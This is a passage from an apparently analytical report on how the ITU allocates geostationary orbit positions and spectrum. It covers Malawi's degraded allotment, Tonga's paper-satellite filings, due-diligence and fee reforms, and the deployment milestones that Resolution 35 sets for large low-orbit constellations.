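If Malawi misses the deadline, the Bureau cancels the assignment and puts the allotment back in the plan. Country A in the earlier example would have lost its place in the queue, but Malawi's allotment has no expiry date, so Malawi would keep its share even if it waited fifty years before trying and then failed.

How usable that share will be depends on what other governments do in the meantime. Engineers measure the effect by comparing the strength of the wanted signal with that of the interference. The plan's designers aimed to keep each interfering network at least 25 dB weaker than the wanted signal, about 1/316 of its power, and all of them together at least 21 dB weaker, about 1/126. If *n* networks each reach the individual limit, the combined margin is 25 − 10 log₁₀ *n* decibels. That is 22 dB for two networks and 20.2 dB for three, so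 three are enough to miss the combined target.

A government that wants an additional system must seek the agreement of every country whose share the system would harm. Until recently, a country that did not answer in time was treated as having agreed, which the ITU calls implicit agreement.

By May 2023, Malawi's allotment had a healthy margin of 25.4 dB in the lower bands, but its margin in the upper bands, which hold five-eighths of its spectrum, had fallen to minus 9.0 dB. The ITU attributes the fall to implicit agreement. At the worst-placed test point, interference in the upper bands would be about eight times as strong as Malawi's own signal. The upper-band margin was about 30 dB, or a factor of a thousand, below the plan's standard.

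Malawi still has its allotment. The procedures in the ITU's Appendix 30B "shall in no way prevent" a country from putting a conforming assignment into operation, so Malawi could lawfully transmit from a satellite at 28° East, though its people might be unable to receive the signal. However, the figure is calculated from the characteristics that governments have registered, and some of those networks may never transmit. Malawi could also try to negotiate changes to the networks with their sponsors, but it has given up much of its bargaining position by keeping silent.

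Malawi's case is extreme. The ITU describes most allotments as not much degraded, and in the lower bands the 2023 tables list only seven low margins as due to implicit agreement. In the upper bands they list 23, ten of them in Africa, including those of Burundi, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Germany and Denmark are on the list too, so missed letters also affect rich countries. But a country that already has satellites in service loses less when its allotment degrades.

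### Who has used the planned bands

According to the ITU's tables, ten countries had converted allotments, either wholly or in one set of bands, by May 2023: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. None is in Africa, and only Mexico is in Latin America. A converted allotment does not necessarily have a satellite in service, so fewer allotments may be in use than were converted.

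Dizard's forecast has held up well. His three examples, Belize, Nepal and the Gambia, all still had unconverted allotments 35 years after the 1988 conference.

Other networks have filled much of the space. In the upper fixed-service bands, the List included 126 networks in 2023. France had registered 16 for itself and 12 for Eutelsat, the European satellite operator. Russia had 17, plus three unconverted allotments. Luxembourg had eight. The only entries from sub-Saharan Africa were two that Côte d'Ivoire had filed for RASCOM, an African regional organization.

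The broadcasting List shows a similar pattern. ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), its status report for March 2025, records 125 networks on the List for downlinks outside the Americas. Luxembourg has the most, with 14, followed by Japan with nine, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa has any.

These figures only partly support the complaint that a plan leaves positions empty. Most countries' own shares are idle, but the bands are in use because governments with satellite industries have registered additional systems in them. The 2007 revision made such systems easier to register, which probably helped put the spectrum to use. It also exposed the idle shares to more interference. By 2023 the ITU was warning that the growing number of additional systems made it "more and more difficult" to fit in a new allotment without harming its quality.

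That warning mattered most to states that joined the ITU after 1988, too late for the original distribution under a plan meant to protect latecomers. Seven of them, including Croatia, Georgia and South Sudan, applied for allotments after the 2019 conference. Every proposed share conflicted with someone else's allotment or assignments, and the Radio Regulations Board had to adopt special measures to help fit them in. By March 2025 the ITU no longer counted those seven as lacking an allotment, but Eritrea, Estonia, Latvia, Saint Lucia, Tajikistan, Timor-Leste and Turkmenistan still had none, nor did Palestine.

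### The repairs of 2019 and 2023

By 2019 the broadcasting shares were in worse condition than the fixed-service ones. The ITU rates each by its equivalent protection margin, the number of decibels by which its protection from interference exceeds the required level. A negative margin means too little protection. In 2000, Malawi's television share at 4.8° East had a downlink margin of at least 3.2 dB. By 2023 that margin was −18.5 dB, and those of Uganda, Chad and Djibouti had fallen below −20 dB.

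The 2019 conference therefore let some countries outside the Americas apply for new broadcasting shares to replace their degraded ones. The procedure, in Resolution 559, gave them priority and used parts of the orbit that earlier limits on broadcasting satellites had kept closed. The Bureau found 55 eligible countries. Of these, 45 applied and 41 completed the process in time for the 2023 conference, which gave replacements to 40 of them and a first share to South Sudan. Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea, Malta and the Seychelles are still trying and hope for a decision in 2027.

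Malawi was one of the 41. Its new position, 23.5° West, had a downlink margin of at least 1.5 dB when it first entered the List. But a dish in central Malawi now has to point about 24 degrees above the horizon instead of about 53, so buildings and hills can block the signal more easily, and the signal passes through more rain.

The repair worked, but only after the affected countries had faced two decades of deterioration and three years of coordination, with a good deal of help from the Bureau. By adopting the procedure, the members also admitted that priority by date had returned to bands meant to be free of it. To undo the damage, they had to move the affected countries to new orbital positions, even though the networks that had caused it kept theirs.

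For the fixed service, the 2019 conference adopted Resolution 170, a special procedure to help countries with nothing on the List obtain an assignment. By March 2025 the Bureau had received no requests under it. The reason is unclear. The procedure may be too complicated, but a country without money or customers for a satellite also has little reason to apply.

The 2023 conference dealt with the main cause of the deterioration. According to ITU's *Space Plans*, a new network may now degrade a country's share beyond the permitted tolerance only if that country's government expressly agrees. This rule applies to the fixed-service plan and to the broadcasting plan outside the Americas. Another measure, Resolution 126, lets a country restore a degraded fixed-service allotment, and two countries had done so by March 2025.

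### Idle reservation against guaranteed entry

Copiz argues that efficient use should take priority over equitable access when the two ITU principles conflict, because countries that reserve positions leave them unused or make them costlier for others. His argument has some support in the planned bands, where few countries use their shares and the technical specifications keep becoming outdated. Even after the 2007 revision, the fixed-service plan is based on ground dishes 5.5 m across in the lower bands and 2.7 m in the upper ones, much larger than businesses and rural users now want.

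First-come, first-served allocation also produces idle reservations, called paper satellites, which exist only as filings. The planned bands carried other countries' traffic while the reserved shares sat unused. Reserving shares therefore wasted less capacity than critics predicted, but it also gave developing countries a weaker guarantee than they had hoped for.

Take-up has also been low because a small country rarely has enough traffic to pay for a satellite that may serve only its own territory. The 1996 rapporteur suggested planning for regions instead, so that neighbours could share one satellite, but noted that African governments would have to agree on the boundaries of each region, some might want to belong to two, and somebody would have to decide who used which frequency. A joint operating company could settle most of these questions, but the governments would have to create it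 first. For most of the countries concerned, the lack of a reserved position was not the largest obstacle to entry.

Even so, governments seem to value a share that they cannot yet use. Forty-five of the 55 eligible countries applied under Resolution 559, though presumably few of them had a broadcasting satellite on order. A share costs little to hold, and a country that gave it up would later have to negotiate with everyone who had filed before it.

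The 2023 rule makes these shares safer, but it will probably leave some capacity unused. A company that wants to serve a region from the planned bands may now need written consent from governments that have no plans to launch a satellite, and any of them can refuse or not reply. The bands are also becoming more valuable to such companies, since the same conference opened the 12.75–13.25 GHz uplink to terminals on aircraft and ships.

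A better design would let others use an idle share on condition that they give it back when its owner is ready to use it. The broadcasting rules outside the Americas do this only to a small extent, by limiting an additional use to 15 years, plus up to 15 more if its characteristics stay the same. The use does not have to stop early even if the country whose share it degrades orders a satellite, so that country could still wait almost 30 years.

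## Tonga, paper satellites and the rules that followed

In the 1980s, outside the planned bands, a government could secure a place in the ITU's queue by describing a satellite, without ordering one or showing that it could pay for one. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, became one of the largest claimants to the geostationary orbit this way, and then leased positions to foreign companies. The ITU spent the next two decades trying to make governments prove that the satellites in their filings were real.

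### Tonga's filings

The plan came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been INTELSAT's chief strategic planner until 1979. In the early 1980s he obtained a US licence for two orbital positions, but the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), withdrew it in 1985 because his company had not committed enough capital to use it. In 1987 he began lobbying Tonga's king to file with the ITU, which had no such capital requirement. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) gives the fullest account.

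Nilson had noticed that INTELSAT was not claiming positions over Asia and the Pacific. The FCC valued telecommunications traffic between the United States and Asia at $2.5 billion in 1989 and estimated that it was growing by nearly 40 percent a year. In February 1989 Nilson and his partners registered a company, Tongasat, as Tonga's exclusive agent in satellite matters for fifty years. Nilson and another American each held 20 percent of the shares. The king's daughter, Princess Pilolevu, initially held 40 percent and soon held 60 percent.

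Accounts differ on how many orbital positions Tonga claimed. According to van Fossen, Tonga registered claims to sixteen on 23 March 1990, and most later writers give that figure. Tupou and Kupu (2000), in *Telecommunications and Pacific Health*, say that Tonga filed for 27 in 1988 and cut them to six in 1990. The higher figure comes from inside Tongasat, where Tupou was marketing director. Tonga may have dropped some of the 27 before it registered the rest.

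The sixteen positions could serve at least two-thirds of the world's population. Nilson hoped to lease each for about $2 million a year, or $32 million in all, which would have raised the Tongan government's revenue by about a quarter.

Five INTELSAT members complained to the International Frequency Registration Board, which then handled ITU filings, that Tonga meant to hoard orbital positions until it could lease them at a profit. In August 1990 INTELSAT itself petitioned the ITU to change the rules, calling Tonga's plan financial speculation and a breach of the Radio Regulations (Galeriu, 2018, *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*). Colombia, which had led the equatorial countries' claim to the orbit in 1976, objected that Tonga was claiming orbital resources and denying others equitable access.

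Galeriu notes that Tonga had not explicitly broken the Regulations. In June 1991 it settled with the Board, keeping six positions until 1999 and giving up the others. It soon added three more, and with nine it ranked sixth in the world, behind the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

### Tenants and neighbours

Tongasat's first customer was Unicom, a Colorado-based company that leased two positions in November 1991 and never put a satellite in either. The second, Rimsat, was an Indiana company incorporated in the Caribbean tax haven of Nevis. It leased two positions for ten years, agreeing to pay $1.2 million at the start, $1.5 million for each satellite and $100,000 a month for the frequencies. Had Rimsat paid in full, Tongasat would have earned about $810,000 a year from each position, well under half of what Nilson had hoped for.

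Rimsat planned to fill the positions with Russian satellites, which cost less than a third as much as Western ones. An old satellite moved to 134° East in August 1993, and new satellites were launched to 130° and 142.5° East within a year. Customers could rent a transponder, the unit that relays one block of frequencies, for as little as $700,000 a year, less than half the normal price.

In July 1992, an Indonesian company moved an eight-year-old satellite to 134° East, a year before Tonga's first satellite arrived there. Tonga threatened to put a satellite in an Indonesian position and jam the country's links, then appealed to the ITU. In 1993 the two governments signed an agreement to share the position for the rest of the Indonesian satellite's life, which they expected to last only five or six months. Tonga later said the arrangement had ended in October 1995, while Indonesia said it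 was indefinite and that two satellites could work there without difficulty.

In 1996 Tonga accused Indonesia of jamming its satellite from a transmitter on Sumatra, which Indonesia denied. Talks in Sydney broke down the following February. After further proceedings in Geneva, both sides adjusted their satellites to share the orbital position. Tonga's earlier filing did not keep Indonesia out of the position, but it gave Tonga grounds to demand a negotiation.

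Tonga's filings were more useful in a dispute with China. In July 1994 a Chinese satellite, Apstar 1, went to 131° East, between a Tongan-registered satellite and a Japanese one, each one degree away. After Tonga and Japan protested, the satellite's owners moved it to 138° East, one of Tonga's unused positions, and began paying Tonga to use the position.

Rimsat went bankrupt in 1995, owing Tongasat $2.5 million. Its Russian suppliers, whom it also owed money, took over its satellites. By early 1998, only two of Tonga's nine positions held satellites that earned Tonga fees. Tongasat survived by finding new tenants, and *Astropolitics of the South Pacific*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes them as mostly Chinese.

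### Speculator or latecomer

Tonga needed far fewer than nine positions for its own communications. Lyall (1996), in *Paralysis by Phantom*, criticized governments that filed for more than their countries needed in order to lease out the surplus, and regarded filings for barely planned satellites as an abuse of procedure. Other latecomers also had to design their systems around each position that Tonga held without a satellite.

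In Tonga's defence, it followed rules that richer countries had written, and those countries had also filed for more than they used. By van Fossen's estimate, US-owned satellites occupied almost half the positions. INTELSAT was a competitor as well as a public service, and it aimed for an annual profit of at least 14 percent for shareholders that were mostly in rich countries. A country that cannot afford a satellite can use a position only if someone else supplies one, so an ITU ban on leasing would have kept the orbit for those already able to launch. Tonga's tenants also put up working satellites and offered cheaper service than the established operators.

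Tongasat also promised a jointly managed network for the Pacific islands and set aside 170.75° East for it. But in 2000, ten years after Tongasat first proposed a regional system, Tupou and Kupu were still inviting governments to join. Meanwhile, Tonga's own telephone company had ordered INTELSAT ground stations for five islands.

The income was modest. The government was to receive half of the lease money, and the public trust fund that took its share received about $636,000 in 1994 and $492,000 in 1995. In 1998 Princess Pilolevu refused to explain how Tongasat divided its revenue with the government. Van Fossen concluded that a small elite had gained far more than the country had.

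Tonga's poverty is a better argument for leasing positions than for filing for sixteen of them. One or two would have given Tonga something to trade and left more room for other latecomers. The ITU had no rule that distinguished a few filings from sixteen, and others soon copied the idea. GE Americom, a large US operator, sought twelve positions through Gibraltar, and another US company obtained one through the Marshall Islands.

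### Why overfiling paid

Even governments that disapproved of Tonga had reason to file for more than they needed. Leive's *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur* (1996), a review for ITU members, concluded that the system offered "all benefits and virtually no costs or risks for paper satellites". A government paid the ITU nothing to file and faced no penalty if it never launched.

Filing for an orbital position is worthwhile when the rent a tenant would pay, multiplied by the chance of finding one, exceeds the cost of filing. At Nilson's hoped-for rent of $2 million a year, a ten-year lease would bring in $20 million. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a lease is worth $20,000, which was probably more than the paperwork cost. A government that reasoned this way would file for every position it could plausibly describe.

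Leive found that some governments filed to block a rival or to obtain rights they could pass on to someone else. Others filed for spare positions because they expected to lose some in coordination, and two governments complained of filings for ten positions to support one or two satellites. Governments also padded individual filings, for instance by claiming worldwide coverage for a single movable beam. Padding was partly excusable, because nobody could predict which markets a satellite under construction would serve fifteen years later.

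Paper satellites were also useful in negotiations. Lyall pointed out that a government could get a real concession from someone building a satellite by offering to modify one that existed only on paper.

Cancellation was slow. A government could announce a satellite six years before it was due to enter service and then take an automatic three-year extension, for a total of nine years. A satellite's entry in the Master Register stayed there until the government acted to remove it.

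By 1994 governments and companies had proposed two or more satellites for each of more than twenty positions over Asia and the Pacific. The Bureau had to write back about more than half of all filings before it could treat them as complete. Each extra filing also added to the negotiations. If *n* networks could all interfere with one another, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate, so ten networks need 45 agreements and twenty need 190. By 1996 the Bureau had a growing backlog. Leive attributed it to a shortage of money and staff, and found that paper satellites made it worse.

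Roberts's *A Lost Connection* reported around 2000 that the ITU expected the number of geostationary satellites almost to double by September 2003. His figures for the three main frequency bands add up to 592 satellites, although he may have counted some twice. Rao and Szumilo's totals for 2021 add up to 504 working satellites. The definitions may differ, but much of the expected growth evidently never happened.

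### Disclosure, fees and a shorter limit

In 1994 ITU members meeting in Kyoto adopted Resolution 18, which called for a review of satellite coordination and planning. It asked for a preliminary report in 1995 and a final one in 1997, according to ITU. Only about fifteen governments had given Leive their views by September 1996. Most of them could accept some form of "due diligence", which would require a government to show that it seriously intended to launch.

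The 1997 conference adopted this idea as Resolution 49, which took effect on 22 November of that year. A government must name the company building the satellite and the company launching it, and give the number of satellites ordered and the delivery or launch dates. *Administrative due diligence* (Vo, 2022) explains the current procedure. The Bureau sends a reminder six months before the filing's time limit ends, and cancels the network if the information still has not arrived 30 days after the limit.

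The disclosure therefore comes too late to help the next country to file. In the earlier example, country A could hold 60° East for seven years before naming a manufacturer, while country B designed its satellite to accommodate A's. Leive had outlined a stricter version, in which the information would be due two or three years before launch and later filers could ignore any network for which it had not been supplied.

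He also warned that a satellite contract often binds the buyer only once certain conditions are met, so even a truthful disclosure might not prove much. The Bureau checks whether the information is complete, but it does not audit the contract. A later resolution, reprinted by ITU in 2015, recorded that the procedure had "not yet had any impact" on the reservation of unused capacity.

In 1999 the ITU began charging applicants fees to recover some of the cost of processing their filings. By 2017 the fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros, according to Galeriu. But if an orbital position might earn $20 million, a fee of $20,000 deters only applicants who think their chance of success is below one in a thousand.

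The members also shortened the time limit from nine years to the current seven. ITU's *Report of the Special Committee to the Director of the Radiocommunication Bureau* (1997), which concluded the review, recommended five years plus an extension of no more than two, granted only for defined reasons. The shorter limit frees abandoned positions sooner, although a government can file again as soon as its old claim lapses.

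The committee proposed no change to the rules on transferring positions, so countries could still lease them out, a practice Tonga had pioneered. It also left for later study the question of how long working satellites should keep their rights, though some governments had recently filed for networks with lifetimes of up to 50 years.

### The deposit that governments did not adopt

A fee set to recover costs is too small to discourage speculation, so some governments proposed a returnable deposit. Lyall describes a paper, co-sponsored by Luxembourg, that would have required a deposit of 2 percent of the cost of each satellite for every 1,000 MHz of spectrum requested. The government would get the deposit back when the satellite entered service, or forfeit it if that never happened. The first 1,000 MHz would be free for purely national systems and for those serving less-developed countries.

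For a $100 million satellite using 1,000 MHz, the deposit would be $2 million. If a successful filing is worth $20 million and a failed one forfeits the deposit, filing is profitable only when the chance of success, *p*, satisfies 20*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/11. The interest lost on the deposit would raise this threshold slightly. The deposit would be a minor burden for an operator with a satellite on order. Sixteen speculative filings like Tonga's would have tied up $32 million, unless Tonga had qualified for the exemption.

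Another proposal was an annual fee for every network in the Master Register. Unlike a deposit, which discourages governments from making empty claims, an annual fee gives them a reason to give up old ones.

Opponents argued that poor countries would find either charge harder to pay. Supporters replied that every developing country's filing was backed by an operator or manufacturer that could afford to pay. This was true of Tonga, but less obviously true of a government planning its own first satellite. Members would also have had to decide what to refund when a satellite was late or when coordination had forced its owner to change the design, and they might have had to amend the ITU's constitution.

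The Special Committee reported no consensus on deposits or annual fees, without naming the governments opposed. Some members wanted to introduce annual fees at once and hold deposits in reserve. The majority wanted to try disclosure first and reconsider fees and deposits in 1999 if it did not work. The members still called financial measures "premature" in the resolution admitting that disclosure had had no impact.

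Lyall suggested that the ITU could act without new rules. He argued that an international organization has whatever powers its functions require, so the ITU could send back filings that did not look genuine or exceeded a country's needs, much as it had negotiated Tonga down to six orbital positions. He doubted this would happen soon. Bureau staff would have had to judge a government's intentions, and members had always been reluctant to let them.

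### Proving that a satellite is there

Two Iranian filings showed how much the ITU relied on governments to report truthfully. Iran had registered Zohreh-1 at 34° East and Zohreh-2 at 26° East, but the Radio Regulations Board had reason to believe that neither satellite had ever been launched.

The Board avoided deciding whether the Zohreh-1 satellite existed. It ruled in July 2011 that Iran had suspended operation for longer than the two years then allowed, and deleted the entry. It gave Iran a last chance to use the position, but Iran lost the frequencies in 2012.

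Iran first reported in 1995 that the Zohreh-2 satellite was in service at 26° East. France, which was next in line, argued that Iran had never brought the frequencies into use. The Board suspected that a series of other satellites had occupied the position, making it look as if Zohreh-2 was there. It still declined to contradict a government and kept Iran's entry, but told Iran, France and Saudi Arabia to coordinate. According to Galeriu, France eventually received half the frequencies, and Iran and Saudi Arabia had to divide the rest.

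In 2009, more than a decade after Resolution 49, the ITU asked its members to remove unused entries from the Master Register and said that it would enforce the request. Governments and the ITU removed 145 satellite networks, 45 percent of those investigated, which implies that about 320 were investigated. The investigation probably concentrated on suspicious entries, so the share for the whole register would have been lower.

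Until 2012 the Regulations did not define what counted as bringing a frequency into use. That year's conference agreed on the 90-day test, so a government can no longer meet the requirement with a satellite that only passes through the orbital position.

Meeting the test takes ninety days, about 1.6 percent of a satellite's fifteen-year life. For a $100 million satellite, that time is worth about $1.6 million, so the test works like a fee not far below the deposit that governments had declined to adopt. But an owner can also meet the test with an ageing satellite that has few customers, which costs much less.

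After a satellite leaves, suspension can last up to three years, a year longer than Iran was allowed. A government that conceals the gap for more than six months loses some of that time. If it reports after *m* months, it has 36 − (*m* − 6) months from the day service stopped. A government that waits a year therefore has 30 months in total, of which 18 remain. If it waits 21 months, the limit is also 21 months, so no time is left.

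### What the rules have changed

The rules now remove unused claims more reliably, but governments still make them. The ITU circular on networks due to expire in the second half of 2025 lists 121 with a geostationary position. In December 2024, six to twelve months before expiry, governments had notified the Bureau of assignments for only 16 of them. For the other 105, the Bureau also lacked the manufacturer and launch details that Resolution 49 requires. Some governments may have filed later, since many leave the paperwork until the last moment.

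France had the most of the 105, with 24, followed by the United Arab Emirates with 18, while Tonga had none. One French series covered fifteen positions between 12.5° West and 36° East, and France had notified one of them. So countries with established satellite industries still commonly file for many positions to secure a few.

Overfiling does not seem to have kept commercial satellites away from the best markets. Rao and Szumilo found that satellite numbers rise roughly in proportion to reachable income. They estimated an elasticity of 0.82 for 2021 and 0.91 for 2010–2021, neither clearly different from 1, the value for exact proportion. If paper satellites had blocked the richest longitudes on a large scale, there would probably be fewer satellites there than income predicts.

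This evidence is indirect. The estimates cannot separate the effect of old filings from that of ordinary crowding. They cover only operators that launched satellites, and they do not show which countries hold the filings. Of the 321 commercial satellites in 2021, 116 were over the Americas, 82 over Europe and Africa, 51 over East and Southeast Asia, 42 over the Middle East and South Asia, and 30 over the Pacific. These counts do not show ownership, since a satellite over Africa may belong to a European company. On the arc facing China, where several of Tonga's positions lie, the dominant operators are companies that the Chinese state controls or partly controls.

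Demand for geostationary positions may also be weakening. In a simulation by Rao and Szumilo, low-orbit competitors take 30 percent of the revenue available to geostationary satellites, and the number of longitudes worth occupying commercially falls from 189 to 156. Fewer operators would then pay for a place in the ITU's filing queue, which could reduce overfiling more than the ITU's rules have.

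### One satellite for several claims

An operator can use the same satellite to meet the 90-day test for several filings. It can park an old satellite at one position for 90 days, suspend the assignment and move the satellite to the next position. If each move takes 30 days, the satellite needs 120 days per position and could visit nine positions in 1,080 days. It would return to the first one 990 days after leaving it, within the three-year limit. Considering only the time limits, one satellite could keep nine filings valid until it ran out of fuel, if it could work on all the filed frequencies.

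Tonga may have tried something similar under the older rules. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) quoted a suggestion that the nine years had run out on several of Tonga's positions, and that Tonga had moved a salvaged satellite into one of them to save the claim.

ITU members responded to the practice in 2015. A government that brings a position into use must now disclose whether the same satellite was used to do this for another position in the previous three years. The rule makes satellite-hopping visible but does not ban it, partly because operators have good reasons to move satellites, such as replacing one that has failed. To enforce a ban, somebody would again have to judge a government's intentions, in this case whether it moved a satellite for such a reason or only to claim a position by keeping it there for 90 days.

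Companies can still choose which government files for them. In October 2023 SpaceX, the American launch and satellite company, filed for a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga (de Selding, 2023, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*).

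## Low-orbit constellations and deployment deadlines

SpaceX's filing through Tonga was part of a rush for low orbit that began in about 2015, when governments sent the ITU large filings for OneWeb, SpaceX, Thales Alenia Space, Telesat and KleoConnect within a few months of one another. Unlike a geostationary filing, which claims one position, a low-orbit filing can describe thousands of satellites. Until 2019, a government could keep the filing valid for all of them by launching just one.

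### A million satellites on file

*One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023) counted the claims in the ITU's database of filings as received. It covered every constellation of ten or more satellites filed from January 2017 to December 2022, and tried to leave out repeat filings for the same satellites. It found more than 300 constellations totalling over a million satellites, more than 115 times the number then working in orbit. More than 90 of the constellations had over 1,000 satellites each, and eight had over 10,000. China had filed about 65 of the constellations and the United States about 45.

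Rwanda accounts for roughly a third of the million satellites. In September 2021 it filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320. Rwanda cannot launch satellites itself, and press reports linked the filing to E-Space, a French-registered company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for 116,640 satellites for E-Space, and a trade report said the company had scaled back the Rwandan network. If any of the Rwandan filing still stands, its first satellite must be in orbit by September 2028.

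Several companies have filed through more than one government. Norway, Germany and the United States filed for SpaceX, and Britain, France and Mexico for OneWeb. Papua New Guinea filed for the American company Omnispace, and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. Falle and colleagues compare this with flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries that inspect them lightly. They do not accuse the small countries of bad faith, since filing lets them enter an industry they could not otherwise join, which was also the best defence of Tonga's filings.

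Some companies split one constellation among many filings. SpaceX's second-generation Starlink network is split among about 22 ITU filings. A low-orbit system must keep the combined signal from its satellites below set limits to protect geostationary satellites, and the ITU has found that some operators split their filings because the whole constellation would exceed those limits. The ITU advises against the practice but has not banned it.

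Falle and colleagues expect that most of the million satellites will never fly. The number is a poor forecast, but it gives an idea of how much a later filer may have to check its own plans against. It also helps to explain the queue. The ITU's secretary-general, quoted in Alta Grove's *ITU secretary general takes stock of space sustainability efforts*, said that requests for spectrum and orbits had multiplied by 5.5 in a decade. In March 2026 the Bureau was taking 14 months to publish a coordination request, against the four that the Regulations allow, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). That uses up a sixth of a newcomer's seven years before it has an official list of the governments it must negotiate with. (The ITU's governing council has since decided to strengthen the space department for two years to clear the backlog.)

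### China's filings of December 2025

In the last week of 2025, China filed for about 200,000 more satellites. Nearly all belong to two systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. The applicant is the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, a consortium of universities, companies and state bodies in Hebei province. Hill points out in *Weekly Wrap* that the institute registered in China on 30 December, one day after the filings went in.

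Published satellite totals for the batch differ. Hill gives 203,000, and the state broadcaster CGTN gives "more than 200,000". The list in China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* adds up to about 198,800, including 2,664 for China Mobile and 1,296 for Spacesail, the company behind the Qianfan constellation. In June 2026, Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026) reported a higher figure, taken from a computer-hardware site. That figure probably does not reflect a new filing, since China in Space had counted 50,730 satellites in China's earlier large constellations, and adding the two CTC systems gives 244,158.

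Even the total of 193,428 satellites for the two CTC systems may be too high, because the filings list the same number of satellites and could describe one fleet using different frequencies. China in Space reports an advance notice and a coordination request for CTC-1 but does not give a filing type for CTC-2.

Nobody outside the consortium seems to know what the satellites are for. One member university mentions security in "low-altitude electromagnetic space", a phrase too vague to identify a purpose. According to China in Space, Chinese commentators have suggested that the filing is meant to secure frequencies ahead of competitors, or to provoke an international argument about first-come, first-served allocation. The filing could serve both purposes. China had recently complained at the United Nations about the frequencies and orbits that Starlink was taking up, and if the complaint failed,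 China would still have an early claim.

### Resolution 35

The ITU's main defence against such claims is Resolution 35, which its members adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023. It applies to constellations in the fixed, mobile and broadcasting satellite services, in listed bands between 10.7 and 51.4 GHz. These include the bands in which Starlink and OneWeb serve most of their customers. In the presentation *A milestone approach for NGSO systems*, ITU official Zhang (2022) describes the aim as a balance between preventing spectrum warehousing and meeting operators' practical needs.

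The resolution leaves the original deadline alone: one working satellite within seven years of filing. Three milestones follow, and they run from the end of the seven years even if the first satellite arrived early:

- after two more years, 10 percent of the constellation must be in orbit;
- after five, 50 percent;
- after seven, all of it.

Press accounts often start this clock at the filing itself, which makes the deadlines look seven years tighter than they are.

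A government that misses a milestone keeps its filing but must send the Bureau a smaller version within 90 days. After the first milestone, the smaller version may include at most ten times the number of satellites in orbit. The limit falls to twice that number after the second milestone and to the number in orbit after the third. The smaller system can keep the original priority date if the government commits that it will not cause more interference or require more protection than the larger one.

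If a filing describes *F* satellites, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers in orbit at the three milestones, the operator keeps a claim to the smallest of *F*, 10*a*, 2*b* and *c* satellites, ignoring rounding. Nothing in the resolution ends that claim after the third milestone, so an operator that keeps replacing its satellites can keep renewing it, much as country A could at 60° East.

The list of bands with deployment milestones leaves out some lower and higher frequencies. SpaceX's Tongan network is in the W-band, which starts at about 75 GHz, and E-Space's French network is in the C-band, below 10.7 GHz. In those bands, a single working satellite still brings the whole constellation into use, with no milestones afterwards.

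### CTC-1, from 2025 to 2039

Suppose the ITU received complete information for CTC-1 on 29 December 2025 and its frequencies are in the listed bands. Suppose also that China builds a very large constellation, but a smaller one than it filed for.

| Deadline | Needed if CTC-1 stays on schedule | Needed in this example | In orbit in this example | Size of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
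| 29 December 2032 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96,714 |
| 29 December 2034 | 9,671 | 9,671 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 29 December 2037 | 48,357 | 25,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 29 December 2039 | 96,714 | 24,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

China could miss every deployment milestone after launching its first satellite and still end up with a protected constellation about twice the size of today's Starlink, with a 2025 priority date. If it launched one satellite and then stopped, its claim would fall to ten satellites in early 2035.

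Keeping the full claim would be extremely hard. Between the end of 2034 and the end of 2037, China would have to launch about 12,900 satellites a year for CTC-1 alone, not counting replacements. By Hill's figures, SpaceX launched 2,300 in 2025, while China's large constellations managed about 200. Cheaper reusable rockets may make this much easier by the 2030s, but some reduction in the claim seems likely.

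For a latecomer, the timing matters more than the eventual size. Suppose a group of African countries files in June 2027 for 600 satellites in the same band. They would have to coordinate with all 96,714 satellites in the CTC-1 filing. Their first satellite would be due by June 2034, six months before China's first milestone. They would have to design, finance and start their system before the rules established whether the claim ahead of them was for 96,714 satellites or ten.

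### Who has met the milestones

The ITU publishes a table of constellations subject to Resolution 35. In the 15 April 2025 version, twelve entries had a result for the first milestone, seven "met" and five "not met". Those that met it include STEAM-1 and STEAM-2, which Norway filed for SpaceX, and L5, which Britain filed for OneWeb.

The ITU's count of deployed satellites comes from government declarations and may be much lower than the number in orbit. The STEAM-1 filing describes 4,408 satellites, so it needed 440 by June 2023. Norway declared 442, when SpaceX had about 4,500 in orbit. OneWeb's L5 filing describes 2,692 satellites and narrowly passed its first milestone with 279, but its second, in 2026, required 1,346. OneWeb had about 630 in orbit in July 2023, enough to keep a claim to 1,260.

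The table also gives some reason to doubt that reductions happen promptly. COMMSTELLATION, a Canadian system, had one satellite in orbit when it missed its first milestone in January 2023. The formula would reduce it to ten satellites, but more than two years later the table still showed 118. The Bureau may not have updated the entry. O3B-C, a British system that also missed a milestone, appears with 40 satellites notified and four deployed, the ten-to-one ratio a reduction would produce.

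Ten filings each had only one satellite in orbit but together covered 11,970 satellites, though some of the filings probably overlap. The largest, a French filing called AST-NG-NC-QV, covered 5,538 satellites and needed 553 in orbit by August 2025.

### Liechtenstein asks for more time

Liechtenstein has two filings of 288 satellites each, 3ECOM-1 and 3ECOM-3. Their previous holder brought them into use in 2020, and Rivada Space Networks acquired them in early 2022, during a shareholder dispute. Rivada then had to have 28 satellites working under the first filing by June 2023 and 28 under the second by September.

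Liechtenstein and the company asked for another year. Rivada's *Seeking Regulatory Mercy* describes the request as a petition on behalf of every constellation subject to Resolution 35. The Radio Regulations Board refused it in July 2022, which did not surprise de Selding in *ITU Board rejects Liechtenstein deadline-waiver request for 2 LEO constellations*. Giving every constellation another year would have amounted to amending the resolution, which is a matter for a conference.

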